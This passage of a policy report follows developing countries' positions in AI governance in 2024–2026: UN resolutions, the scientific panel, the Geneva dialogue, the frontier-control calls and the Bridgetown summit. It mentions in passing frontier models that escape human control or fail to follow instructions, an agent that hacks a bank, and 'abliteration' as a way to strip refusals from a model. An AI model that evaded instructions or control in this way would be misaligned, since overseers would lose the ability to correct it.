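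Singapore's interests explain much of this. As a small trading state, it gains from common standards, and it could become the place where companies have their models tested for the Asian market. The Call's promise of "trusted evaluation" for every region would create work for Singaporean institutions. Indonesia would at first be a customer for those tests. It has more than 280 million people, so it also has less need of international rules to make foreign companies listen, as the Grok episode suggested.

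Indonesia has not publicly explained its absence from the Call's launch list, and none of this proves that it refused. As in Brazil's case, BRICS membership is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Malaysia is somewhere between the two. It hosts the Network, yet its prime minister did not sign the Call at the launch either. In New Delhi, Gobind described his government's approach as building capacity at home while leading coordination in the region. Malaysia has put its effort into regional institutions and taken on the burden of making the Network work, which Indonesia has so far avoided.

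### Whether the regional texts changed Indonesian policy

Concerns about frontier AI reached the Indonesian government mainly through the summits. Indonesia had signed two texts about severe or catastrophic harm, and nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, before ASEAN wrote anything on the subject. The ASEAN texts that followed were weaker than those Indonesia had already signed. If they influenced Indonesian policy at all, they probably confirmed that deepfakes, bias and data protection were the respectable subjects for a developing country to work on first.

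Indonesia's ministers would probably have made the same choices without the ASEAN guides. The country's own plans had put skills, infrastructure and industry first since 2020, and the guides are not binding, so a government with a strong interest in frontier risk could have gone beyond them. But the guides make Indonesia's lack of a policy on catastrophic risk easier to defend, because officials can point to a text, also endorsed by Singapore, that leaves the matter for future consideration.

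The page on frontier risks could also help someone who wants to change this. It is an official description of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that an Indonesian minister approved, and it is not associated with Washington or London. ASEAN describes its first guide as a living document that its officials should review periodically, and much has happened since January 2025, including the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model and the incidents that prompted the Call. Every member, including Indonesia, would have to agree to move the page from future consideration into the main list of risks. That agreement would show more about Indonesia's position than another signature at a summit.

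## The UN General Assembly's AI resolutions of 2024 and the bodies that followed

Indonesia has no domestic policy on catastrophic risk, but it co-sponsored both general resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, as did Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The United States led the first, in March, and China led the second, in July. Neither resolution mentions catastrophic risk. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance, which developing countries have used mostly to ask for access and a say in the rules.

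### How the Assembly adopts a resolution

A resolution usually starts with one government or a small group of governments, which writes a draft and invites other delegations to negotiate the wording in closed meetings. The lead sponsor then submits the draft to the UN Secretariat, which publishes it under a number. The American draft became A/78/L.49, where 78 refers to the Assembly's 78th annual session. Other governments can co-sponsor a draft at any point until the Assembly acts on it. Co-sponsorship is free and does not oblige a government to carry out the text.

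The General Assembly adopts a draft resolution by consensus if no delegation requests a vote. If one does, each of the 193 members has one vote, and most subjects need only a simple majority of those voting yes or no. Either way, a resolution on a subject like AI does not bind governments.

Consensus means only that no government called for a vote. A government with strong objections may stay silent because it has already negotiated the worst wording out of the text or does not want to stand alone.

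The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the annual meeting, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States let it pass, though it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the country cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. Less than six months later, the United States told the Assembly that both new bodies went well beyond the UN's mandate.

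### Who co-sponsored the texts of 2024

The American draft resolution had 55 sponsors on 11 March 2024 and 123 when the Assembly adopted it ten days later as resolution 78/265, according to the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China's draft, A/78/L.86, had 28 sponsors on 25 June and 143 when the Assembly adopted it on 1 July as resolution 78/311, according to the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Both passed without a vote.

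| Country | US-led text, 78/265 | China-led text, 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | On the original draft | Joined before adoption |
| India | Joined before adoption | Not a co-sponsor |
| Indonesia | Joined before adoption | On the original draft |
| Kenya | On the original draft | Joined before adoption |
| Nigeria | Joined before adoption | On the original draft |

The two lists of co-sponsors have 104 countries in common, including the United States and China, which each co-sponsored the other's resolution. Of these, 53 are members of the Group of 77 (G77), not counting China. Excluding the Gulf monarchies, Singapore, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan leaves 44 developing countries that co-sponsored both. More than 35 other G77 members co-sponsored only the Chinese resolution, including Cuba, Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda. Thirteen co-sponsored only the American one, including Argentina, India,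 the Philippines and Senegal.

Co-sponsorship shows that a government was willing to put its name on a text. An early place on the list also suggests contact with the lead sponsor, so Nigeria and Indonesia were probably closer to China's drafting than Brazil and Kenya were. But the lists do not show how much a government cared, or what it thought about subjects the drafters left out.

A government's absence from a list of sponsors is even harder to interpret. Rwanda is unlikely to have stayed off the American resolution's list out of hostility to AI safety, because it had signed the much stronger Bletchley warning four months earlier. India's absence from the Chinese resolution's list also seems odd, because India champions help for developing countries. EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists India among the governments already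 promoting the American draft on 14 March. India did not ask for a vote on the Chinese text, and its absence is more likely due to rivalry with Beijing, including a border dispute that turned deadly in 2020, than to the content.

### What the two resolutions contain

The American text, resolution 78/265, has more on safeguards, while the Chinese text has more on resources. Resolution 78/265 calls on governments and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", as quoted by IISD, a Canadian research institute. It also encourages testing before deployment and warns of accidents and malicious actors.

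That warning is the closest either resolution comes to discussing catastrophic risk. Neither mentions frontier models, biological weapons or the loss of human control, although the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration a few months earlier. The drafters probably left these out because they wanted wording that no member would contest.

Both texts also leave out military AI. Resolution 78/265 covers only systems "in the non-military domain", and the American Society of International Law notes that 78/311 does not address military uses. This excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, but not the misuse that worried the ministers at Seoul, because a commercial model that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen is still a civilian system.

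The two resolutions differ on the digital divide mainly in emphasis. Closing the gaps in AI between and within countries is one of many aims in the American resolution but the main subject of the Chinese one, whose remedies include shared knowledge, funding and training. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

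Developing countries gained little on technology transfer. Resolution 78/311 lists the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms" as one way to help them, so a company or government that owns a technology can refuse to share it or charge more than a poor country can afford. The American text does not oblige anyone to transfer technology either.

The Chinese text also calls for a fair business environment, and Beijing had its own interest in that. When the General Assembly adopted it, Fu criticised a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The two governments could support each other's resolutions because neither text required them to change such policies.

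### The votes that reveal positions

In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members of the new scientific panel by a vote of 117 to two, with two abstentions. The United States requested the vote and called the panel and the annual meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions.

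Another 72 members did not vote. Since only four governments opposed the appointments or abstained, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria each voted yes or did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the group's demand for "fair inclusion" in shaping AI's future. The vote is good evidence that few developing countries share Washington's view of the UN's role, but it is not evidence of their views on frontier risk, because the panel also covers AI's opportunities and social effects.

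An earlier vote on military AI separated India from most of the developing world. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against it, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. India said it preferred to keep the subject within the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member could block a new rule. India's support for inclusive UN forums evidently has limits when its own armed forces might face restrictions.

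### The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The panel grew out of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that created it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and write an annual report that brings together existing research. They do not test frontier models themselves and have no power to inspect companies.

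The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates and called the group "geographically diverse", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Mexico's representative also praised its geographic balance. Neither gave a count by region. Resolution 79/325 allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them, far less than their share of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

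The governments invited to Bletchley received advisory seats on the *International AI Safety Report*. The new panel gives scientists from countries outside that group a better chance of writing the assessment. Its subject is also much wider, and governments have begun to compete over what it should study first. At the February meeting, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

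The panel's preliminary report, released in Geneva in July 2026, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, told the meeting that the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines. Few had been tested, and the testing was done by the companies that develop the systems. A representative of the UN's postal agency cited the report's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow instructions. This is much closer to the frontier-risk agenda than anything in the 2024 resolutions.

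### What developing countries said in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, compared with the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Before the dialogue opened, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm.

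Few governments took up that question. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars' review of the written statements, found that access to technology was the only recurring theme. It found very little on which forum should prevent AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, although Uruguay, a member of the group, included them in its own.

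The session on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is the best source of views on frontier risk. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, contains statements from five developing-country governments on the speakers' list. Pakistan made the most developed argument. Its delegate objected that a small number of states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI, often through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," he said. Pakistan wanted shared tools and expertise so that developing countries could check safety claims themselves, and it regarded that ability as part of safety.

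Pakistan was in effect arguing for national or shared testing teams, and it raised the problem of gatekeeping again at a Security Council briefing in September.

Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, called trustworthy AI "a political, social, and developmental challenge" as well as a technical one. He wanted independent audits and final human control over decisions that affect people's rights, jobs or public services. This is a different concern from the loss of control that worries frontier researchers. Garcia also insisted that making rules compatible across countries should not limit a state's right to regulate in its own way.

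Bangladesh went furthest on enforcement, asking for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards. Ethiopia stressed that countries could cooperate without a single global AI law. South Africa, unusually, warned of a risk on its own side of the argument, that the pursuit of digital sovereignty could create "regulatory silos and uneven standards". None of the five mentioned engineered pathogens or AI systems escaping human control. Of the five countries in the table above, only Brazil spoke as a government in this session, though the others had further opportunities to speak during the two days.

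Most of the speakers who raised severe risks were experts or representatives of richer states. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* told delegates that frontier risks were no longer speculative and could lead to catastrophic harm. France called for independent evaluation of models before release. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, replied in effect that people turn to catastrophic risk too quickly, when the most widespread harm, the loss of a shared sense of what is real, is already happening.

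### The co-chairs' summary

El Salvador and Estonia published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access
- persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
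- protection of human rights, and of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

None of these mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. The omission shows that the co-chairs saw no convergence on the subject, though participants may have raised it. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage quoted by the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those disagreements cover most of what an international regime for frontier models would have to settle.

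Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, wanted to go further. She had led the Geneva safety session with Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI. On 21 September, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes and Finlay (2026) proposed that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also called for companies to publish their safety protocols and for a system to monitor and report incidents.

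The Call for control of frontier models appeared the same day, with very similar requests but no signatory from Latin America. A serving Costa Rican minister put her name to the article, though this does not commit her government as a president's signature would. Her support suggests that the Call's list is not a full count of the developing countries where such ideas have official support.

### The proposed global fund

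Developing countries have asked at every stage for money to build AI capacity, and the UN has so far responded only with a proposal. In a report on financing, the United Nations divided the needs into "foundations", such as computing power, data, models and skills, and "enablers", such as national strategies and international cooperation. Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that he wanted a global fund of $3 billion. That is less than half of one per cent of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters this year. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77, the fund would provide a little over $20 million each.

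The sum would not be enough for any country to develop frontier AI, but it could pay for several years of a testing team like the one Pakistan's argument implies. Whether it could be spent that way depends on the fund's rules. Most governments would find a computing centre easier to show to voters, and testing would have to compete for money under headings such as skills or national strategies.

Jahangir and Hendrix report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund at the General Assembly in September. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up in Geneva, asked the Dialogue for financing and measurable progress. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so it needs donors more than another endorsement.

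### Whether the UN is the right forum

The first argument for governing AI through the UN is its broad membership. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that frameworks from the G7, the OECD and similar groups apply only to a small number of states, while people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI and have had the least influence. Smaller forums can invite other countries, as France did this year when it involved India, Kenya and Brazil in the G7's discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Unlike UN members, which keep their seats, invited countries have no right to return. Egriselda López, the Dialogue's Salvadoran co-chair, said many member states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

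Governments benefit less from a seat if they cannot afford to send a delegate. Bogantes and Finlay want a trust fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. Visas are another obstacle. Geetha Raju, a researcher at an Indian centre for responsible AI, could not get one in time to travel to Geneva, so a colleague read her statement.

UN agencies can also do technical work well. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the Geneva session that countries had exchanged weather data for more than 150 years, using common standards and checking forecasts against what happened. The comparison supports shared methods for testing AI, because laboratories in several countries can repeat a test of whether a model evades instructions. It supports forecasts of catastrophe less well, because meteorologists can check their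 predictions every day, whereas nobody can wait for a series of AI disasters to check predictions about them.

The first argument against relying on the UN is that it moves too slowly. A yearly report and a two-day meeting cannot warn a central bank about a model that becomes available the following week. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel 17 months after its first general AI resolution, and the panel's preliminary report took almost another year. Between the panel's appointment and that report, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, expanded access to it, and had two newer models suspended and restored. Demirköz acknowledged the problem in Geneva, saying that the technology has often moved past the rules by the time scientists have evidence.

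The other weakness is a lack of enforcement power. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) welcomes the Dialogue as the first universal platform of its kind but makes clear that it is not a regulator. In February the Assembly voted to appoint scientists over American objections, but it cannot make an American company submit a model for testing. A text weak enough to win Washington's consent would probably leave such tests out.

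These objections are convincing for emergency warnings and for the tests themselves, which need specialists with access to unreleased models. They are weaker for the slower work of agreeing what counts as a serious incident, who should receive a report, and which languages a safety test should cover. Countries without frontier AI developers have useful knowledge about all of these, and a standard written by only a few governments would have to be renegotiated when others rejected it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a UN roadmap that would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

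Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, in time for a UN review that September. Costa Rica has suggested a modest list to start with: shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Governments could accept all of these without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

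## The 2026 calls to control frontier models, from New York to Bridgetown

The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance follow a yearly schedule. Some leaders decided not to wait for them and issued three non-binding texts on the dangers of frontier AI between September and November 2026. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York, France followed with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, and a summit in Barbados ended with a call to action. Kenya and South Africa signed the New York call at its launch, and Sierra Leone was an early signatory of the Paris Call. Most of the developing countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration were not on the first published list of signatories for either of these two calls.

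### Why frontier risk returned

Governments had left catastrophic risk out of the Paris and New Delhi texts, but the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the UN scientific panel's report in July made the subject harder to avoid. "An experiment is being run on our own societies," UN Secretary-General Guterres told delegates in Geneva that month, adding that nobody had consented to it (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

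In early September, warnings came from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote publicly about the speed of development, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

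The comparison explains why a politician would act on a warning he could not check himself. It is weaker as evidence of danger, because a researcher's alarm does not show how likely a loss of control is.

Støre's remarks appeared on 16 September, and the Call came out five days later. If leaders gathered most of the signatures by telephone in those five days, they would naturally have started with governments they already knew well. That may be one reason no Latin American or Caribbean leader was on the first list.

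Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week that month, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Many of those concerns were about jobs, access or who makes the rules, so the figure is a poor measure of how many governments were worried about frontier models.

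### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call demands that companies test models before release, that governments coordinate standards and incident reports, and that UN members explore a new international institution.

In their first demand, the leaders ask companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory for all companies, but the leaders do not ask governments to pass such a law. A signatory could therefore do nothing at home and say that the demand was addressed to companies.

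The proposed institution could call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, but the leaders do not suggest that it could order a company to stop. For a country like Kenya, the right to attend would still be an improvement on June 2026, when foreign governments had no formal part in Washington's decision.

On access, the clause about the gap between countries is only a promise not to widen it. The offer of trusted evaluation goes further, but it concerns the ability to check models. The Call does not mention computing power, which most developing countries have asked for.

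### Who signed the Call

The Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

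The signatories from outside the usual Western group included the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa and the prime minister of Singapore, who all signed in person. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, a slightly weaker commitment that still binds their governments politically.

South Africa's signature is the most informative of these because it was the country's first endorsement of a summit-level text about dangerous frontier models. South Africa had previously signed only the 2025 Paris statement, which did not mention severe risks. Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the UAE had already signed the texts on severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul.

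The United States and China were not on the launch list. France was also absent, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, although Macron would host his own meeting seven weeks later.

By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Gill. That is 12 more states than at the launch. Global Issues' report of his remarks does not name the new signatories, and it remains uncertain whether Brazil, India, Indonesia or Nigeria joined in those two months. If one did, it would be the best available sign that a large developing country had moved towards frontier controls.

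### The Security Council and the dispute over pacing

On 23 September, two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI and international security, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. That day, Guterres urged AI competitors to cooperate and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He said that governments could not ignore warnings from the people who build the technology.

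Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, gave a more guarded answer. Its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his country took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, then added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Jahangir and Hendrix describe his remarks as support for pacing in one place and as a middle position in another. The second description fits better, because taking a proposal seriously does not amount to supporting it.

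Slowing the training of new frontier models would not necessarily widen the gap between Pakistan and the United States. Pakistan trains no such models, and if the leading companies paused training for a year, everyone else would have that year to learn to use existing models. Hospitals and banks in both countries would wait longer for better systems.

The effects of a slowdown depend on what governments restrict. If they delay the release of new models but let companies keep using them internally, the public would see a pause while the companies and their chosen partners continued to gain experience and find software flaws. Mythos showed on a small scale how this could happen. If governments instead enforce a slowdown by limiting sales of advanced chips, a university in Lahore might be unable to buy hardware it wants for ordinary research.

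A fixed limit on training would create a different problem over time. Computing gets cheaper, so in ten years a Pakistani company might reach a level that American and Chinese developers passed in 2025. It would then need permission for something its competitors had done without it.

Supporters of pacing can answer that regulators should measure what a model can do, whatever its size or country of origin. This answers the complaint about latecomers well, but somebody would still have to run the tests and decide when development could resume. Pakistan's delegate in Geneva had already objected that most of the world has no say in either.

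Pakistan's position amounts to conditional support, and diplomats have not yet had to test it. The leaders who signed the Call cite warnings about the speed of development but do not ask for a slowdown. The Paris Call mentions pauses only as a measure developers should be able to impose on their own systems. Guterres came closest to endorsing limits on the pace of development when he said in Barbados that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

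### What other governments said in the general debate

Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers also spoke about AI in the General Assembly's annual debate that week. Besides the Indian and Nigerian statements, Jahangir and Hendrix collected several from developing countries that disagreed about how much to regulate.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted the strongest legal instrument, a UN convention on AI. He urged governments to move towards it faster and said a common legal framework was "long overdue". Unlike the Call his foreign minister had just signed, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. But it would take years to negotiate and would not bind the United States or China unless they joined.

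Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took the opposite view. He promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. Limited liability would cap what a company owes when its agent causes damage. That may attract investors to Buenos Aires, but victims would bear more of the loss, and the victim of a cyberattack could be in another country.

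Barbados was more concerned about who makes the rules. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that because AI would affect every state, every state should have the chance to shape the rules. Wide participation is compatible with strict controls or with none, but Mottley's later remarks in Bridgetown show that she favours fairly strict ones.

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo connected their claims to minerals. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, spoke of processing more of the continent's minerals at home and developing technology there. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, mentioned cobalt, of which her country is by far the largest producer. Both suggested that Africa already supplies part of what the AI industry needs and should get more for it. The argument may help in trade talks, but cobalt goes mostly into batteries, so supplying it gives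 Congo less influence over AI developers than over carmakers.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Two months earlier in Geneva, his country's delegate had asked for binding legal obligations on AI. The two requests are compatible, but they show how much a government's apparent priorities can depend on the meeting. A leader with a few minutes to cover all of foreign policy will usually choose development, even if the government's delegates discuss safety at sessions on that subject.

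In the quoted remarks, none of these six governments asked for tests of biological or cyber capabilities. But three days before Lamola spoke, South Africa had signed a text asking for such tests, so a government's failure to mention them in a speech is poor evidence that it opposes them.

### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

Macron held a working session on AI security on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About fifty participants joined by video, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). The agreed text appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and is separate from the February 2025 Paris summit statement. Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which they had not done with the September Call.

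The signatories are much more specific about danger than the governments that met in Paris in 2025. They name misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. They commit to a common framework for evaluating such models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, with a shared public repository.

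A regulator in a small country could use that repository to compare models without employing its own testers. However, developers would probably treat the most worrying results, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, as sensitive. So the repository would be more useful for judging whether a model leaks data or resists manipulation.

Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to meet standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized". The option to recognise standards may help poorer states, because a government with no AI testing body could use another country's standard, much as small countries often rely on medicine approvals from larger regulators. That government would save money but have little influence over the standard.

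Two other passages concern problems that developing countries faced earlier in the year. Policymakers recognise that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories commit to sharing information and building early-warning systems for serious incidents, but they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so no government yet has a right to be warned.

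A country also needs people to act on a warning, such as an alert about a flaw in banking software. Gill, citing the World Bank's latest *World Development Report*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which contain cyberattacks and restore systems, while low-income countries have six.

The developers acknowledge the risk that open-weight models will be altered through "abliteration", a technique for changing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open development. Developers in Uganda or Indonesia could probably accept this compromise. However, the companies whose open models they build on, Alibaba, Google and Meta, were not among the first signatories, so it has little direct effect on them.

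*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because two companies could run the same test, get the same alarming result, and reach different decisions about release without either breaking its promise.

### Which developing countries signed in Paris

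Published counts of the Paris signatories range from six to 18 states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the text, lists nine states that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Her article came out several hours after the Dutch list, so she probably relied on an earlier version.

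The number of signatories then grew. Gill put it at 17 states on 20 November, and three days later Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Leaders most likely kept adding their names after the meeting, as governments had done after New Delhi.

Sierra Leone is the only state among the nine on the Dutch list that everyone would place in the Global South, though some would include Bahrain. The later signatories may include other developing countries, since these reports give Gill's and Macron's figures without naming the countries counted. Sierra Leone had not signed the main texts at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris in 2025. It is one of the world's poorest countries, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that only middle-income states with AI ambitions take an interest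 in frontier risk.

Kenya, South Africa and Singapore had signed the September Call but were not among the nine. Kenya's absence is a little surprising, because its technology envoy had said that a conversation between Ruto and Macron about children gave AI safety momentum. The Peace Forum turned to that subject on 10 November, and participants promised that AI tools meant for children would be tested and evaluated first, according to the Élysée. The Kenyan government may have cared more about the second day than the first, or it may have signed later.

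The United States took part through its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign, and neither did China. Three leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed commitments that their own government had not endorsed.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados, a small developing state with fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in its capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November. The summit's name included the word "safety", which governments had left out of their New Delhi declaration nine months earlier.

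The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United States planned to send a senior diplomat and that the UN also expected Chinese experts. More than 250 representatives eventually took part, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

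The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity is a statement from the summit as a whole, because governments did not negotiate its text. The organisers had planned for pledges and calls to action, and they kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Unlike a signature on the Finnish-Norwegian Call, the Bridgetown Call does not show that any particular government agrees with it.

The Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to guarantee every country a basic level of computing power.

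Sharing processors makes sense for small states. A Caribbean ministry that wants to adapt a model or test it before buying might need a few hundred processors for several weeks and then none for months. In a shared pool, another country could use them next. Members would have to agree on where to put the machines, who pays for electricity and who goes first in an emergency. Xinhua's account of the proposal included no funding amount or host.

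Language received more attention than at most earlier meetings. The day before, the UN's scientific panel had published a brief on the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. allAfrica quotes the brief's finding that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages "from African languages to Caribbean creoles". For example, a disaster agency could check whether an assistant gives correct hurricane advice in Haitian Creole.

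### Mottley's kill switch

At a public conversation in Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that a buyer should be able to make the right to disconnect a condition of the sale.

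Her first answer directly opposes Milei, who wants to limit such liability, and is close to the Paris signatories' passage on cross-border damage. To collect damages, Barbados would need a court that could hear the case and a company with assets within legal reach. A small state would probably depend on an international agreement or on a court in the company's home country.

Mottley wants a kill switch to disconnect Barbados from a model that has become dangerous, whereas in June governments feared that Washington could disconnect them from models they relied on. A contract could provide such a switch for systems the government buys, as long as officials keep a way to run the service manually. It would not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model to break into a Barbadian bank.

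She has little bargaining power alone. In a video message to the summit, Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. The European Union could credibly make that threat, but a company would lose almost no revenue by leaving Barbados. The Caribbean states would have a better chance if they bought systems jointly or copied conditions that a larger market had already imposed.

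According to 谭's report, Mottley also rejected the choice between safety and access, calling the two inseparable because a country that cannot understand or supervise AI systems cannot protect its people. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he wanted it to spread more quickly in the Global South, where Microsoft has a commercial interest.

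### Guterres's risk-management framework

At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted common approaches to testing, basic transparency, safeguards and standards, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would receive help to put these into practice. Xinhua reports that he urged UN members to develop the framework within a year.

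Before the summit, Gill had described the proposal as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. This makes it easier for governments that dislike outside rules, such as India's, to take part. But it fits less well with Guterres's wish for "independent, credible oversight", because an overseer needs some authority over the companies it examines. If that authority remains national, oversight will be stronger where the developers are based than in other countries that use their models.

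Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how much effort to spend on the idea. Member states could take it up at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, but they have not agreed to do so.

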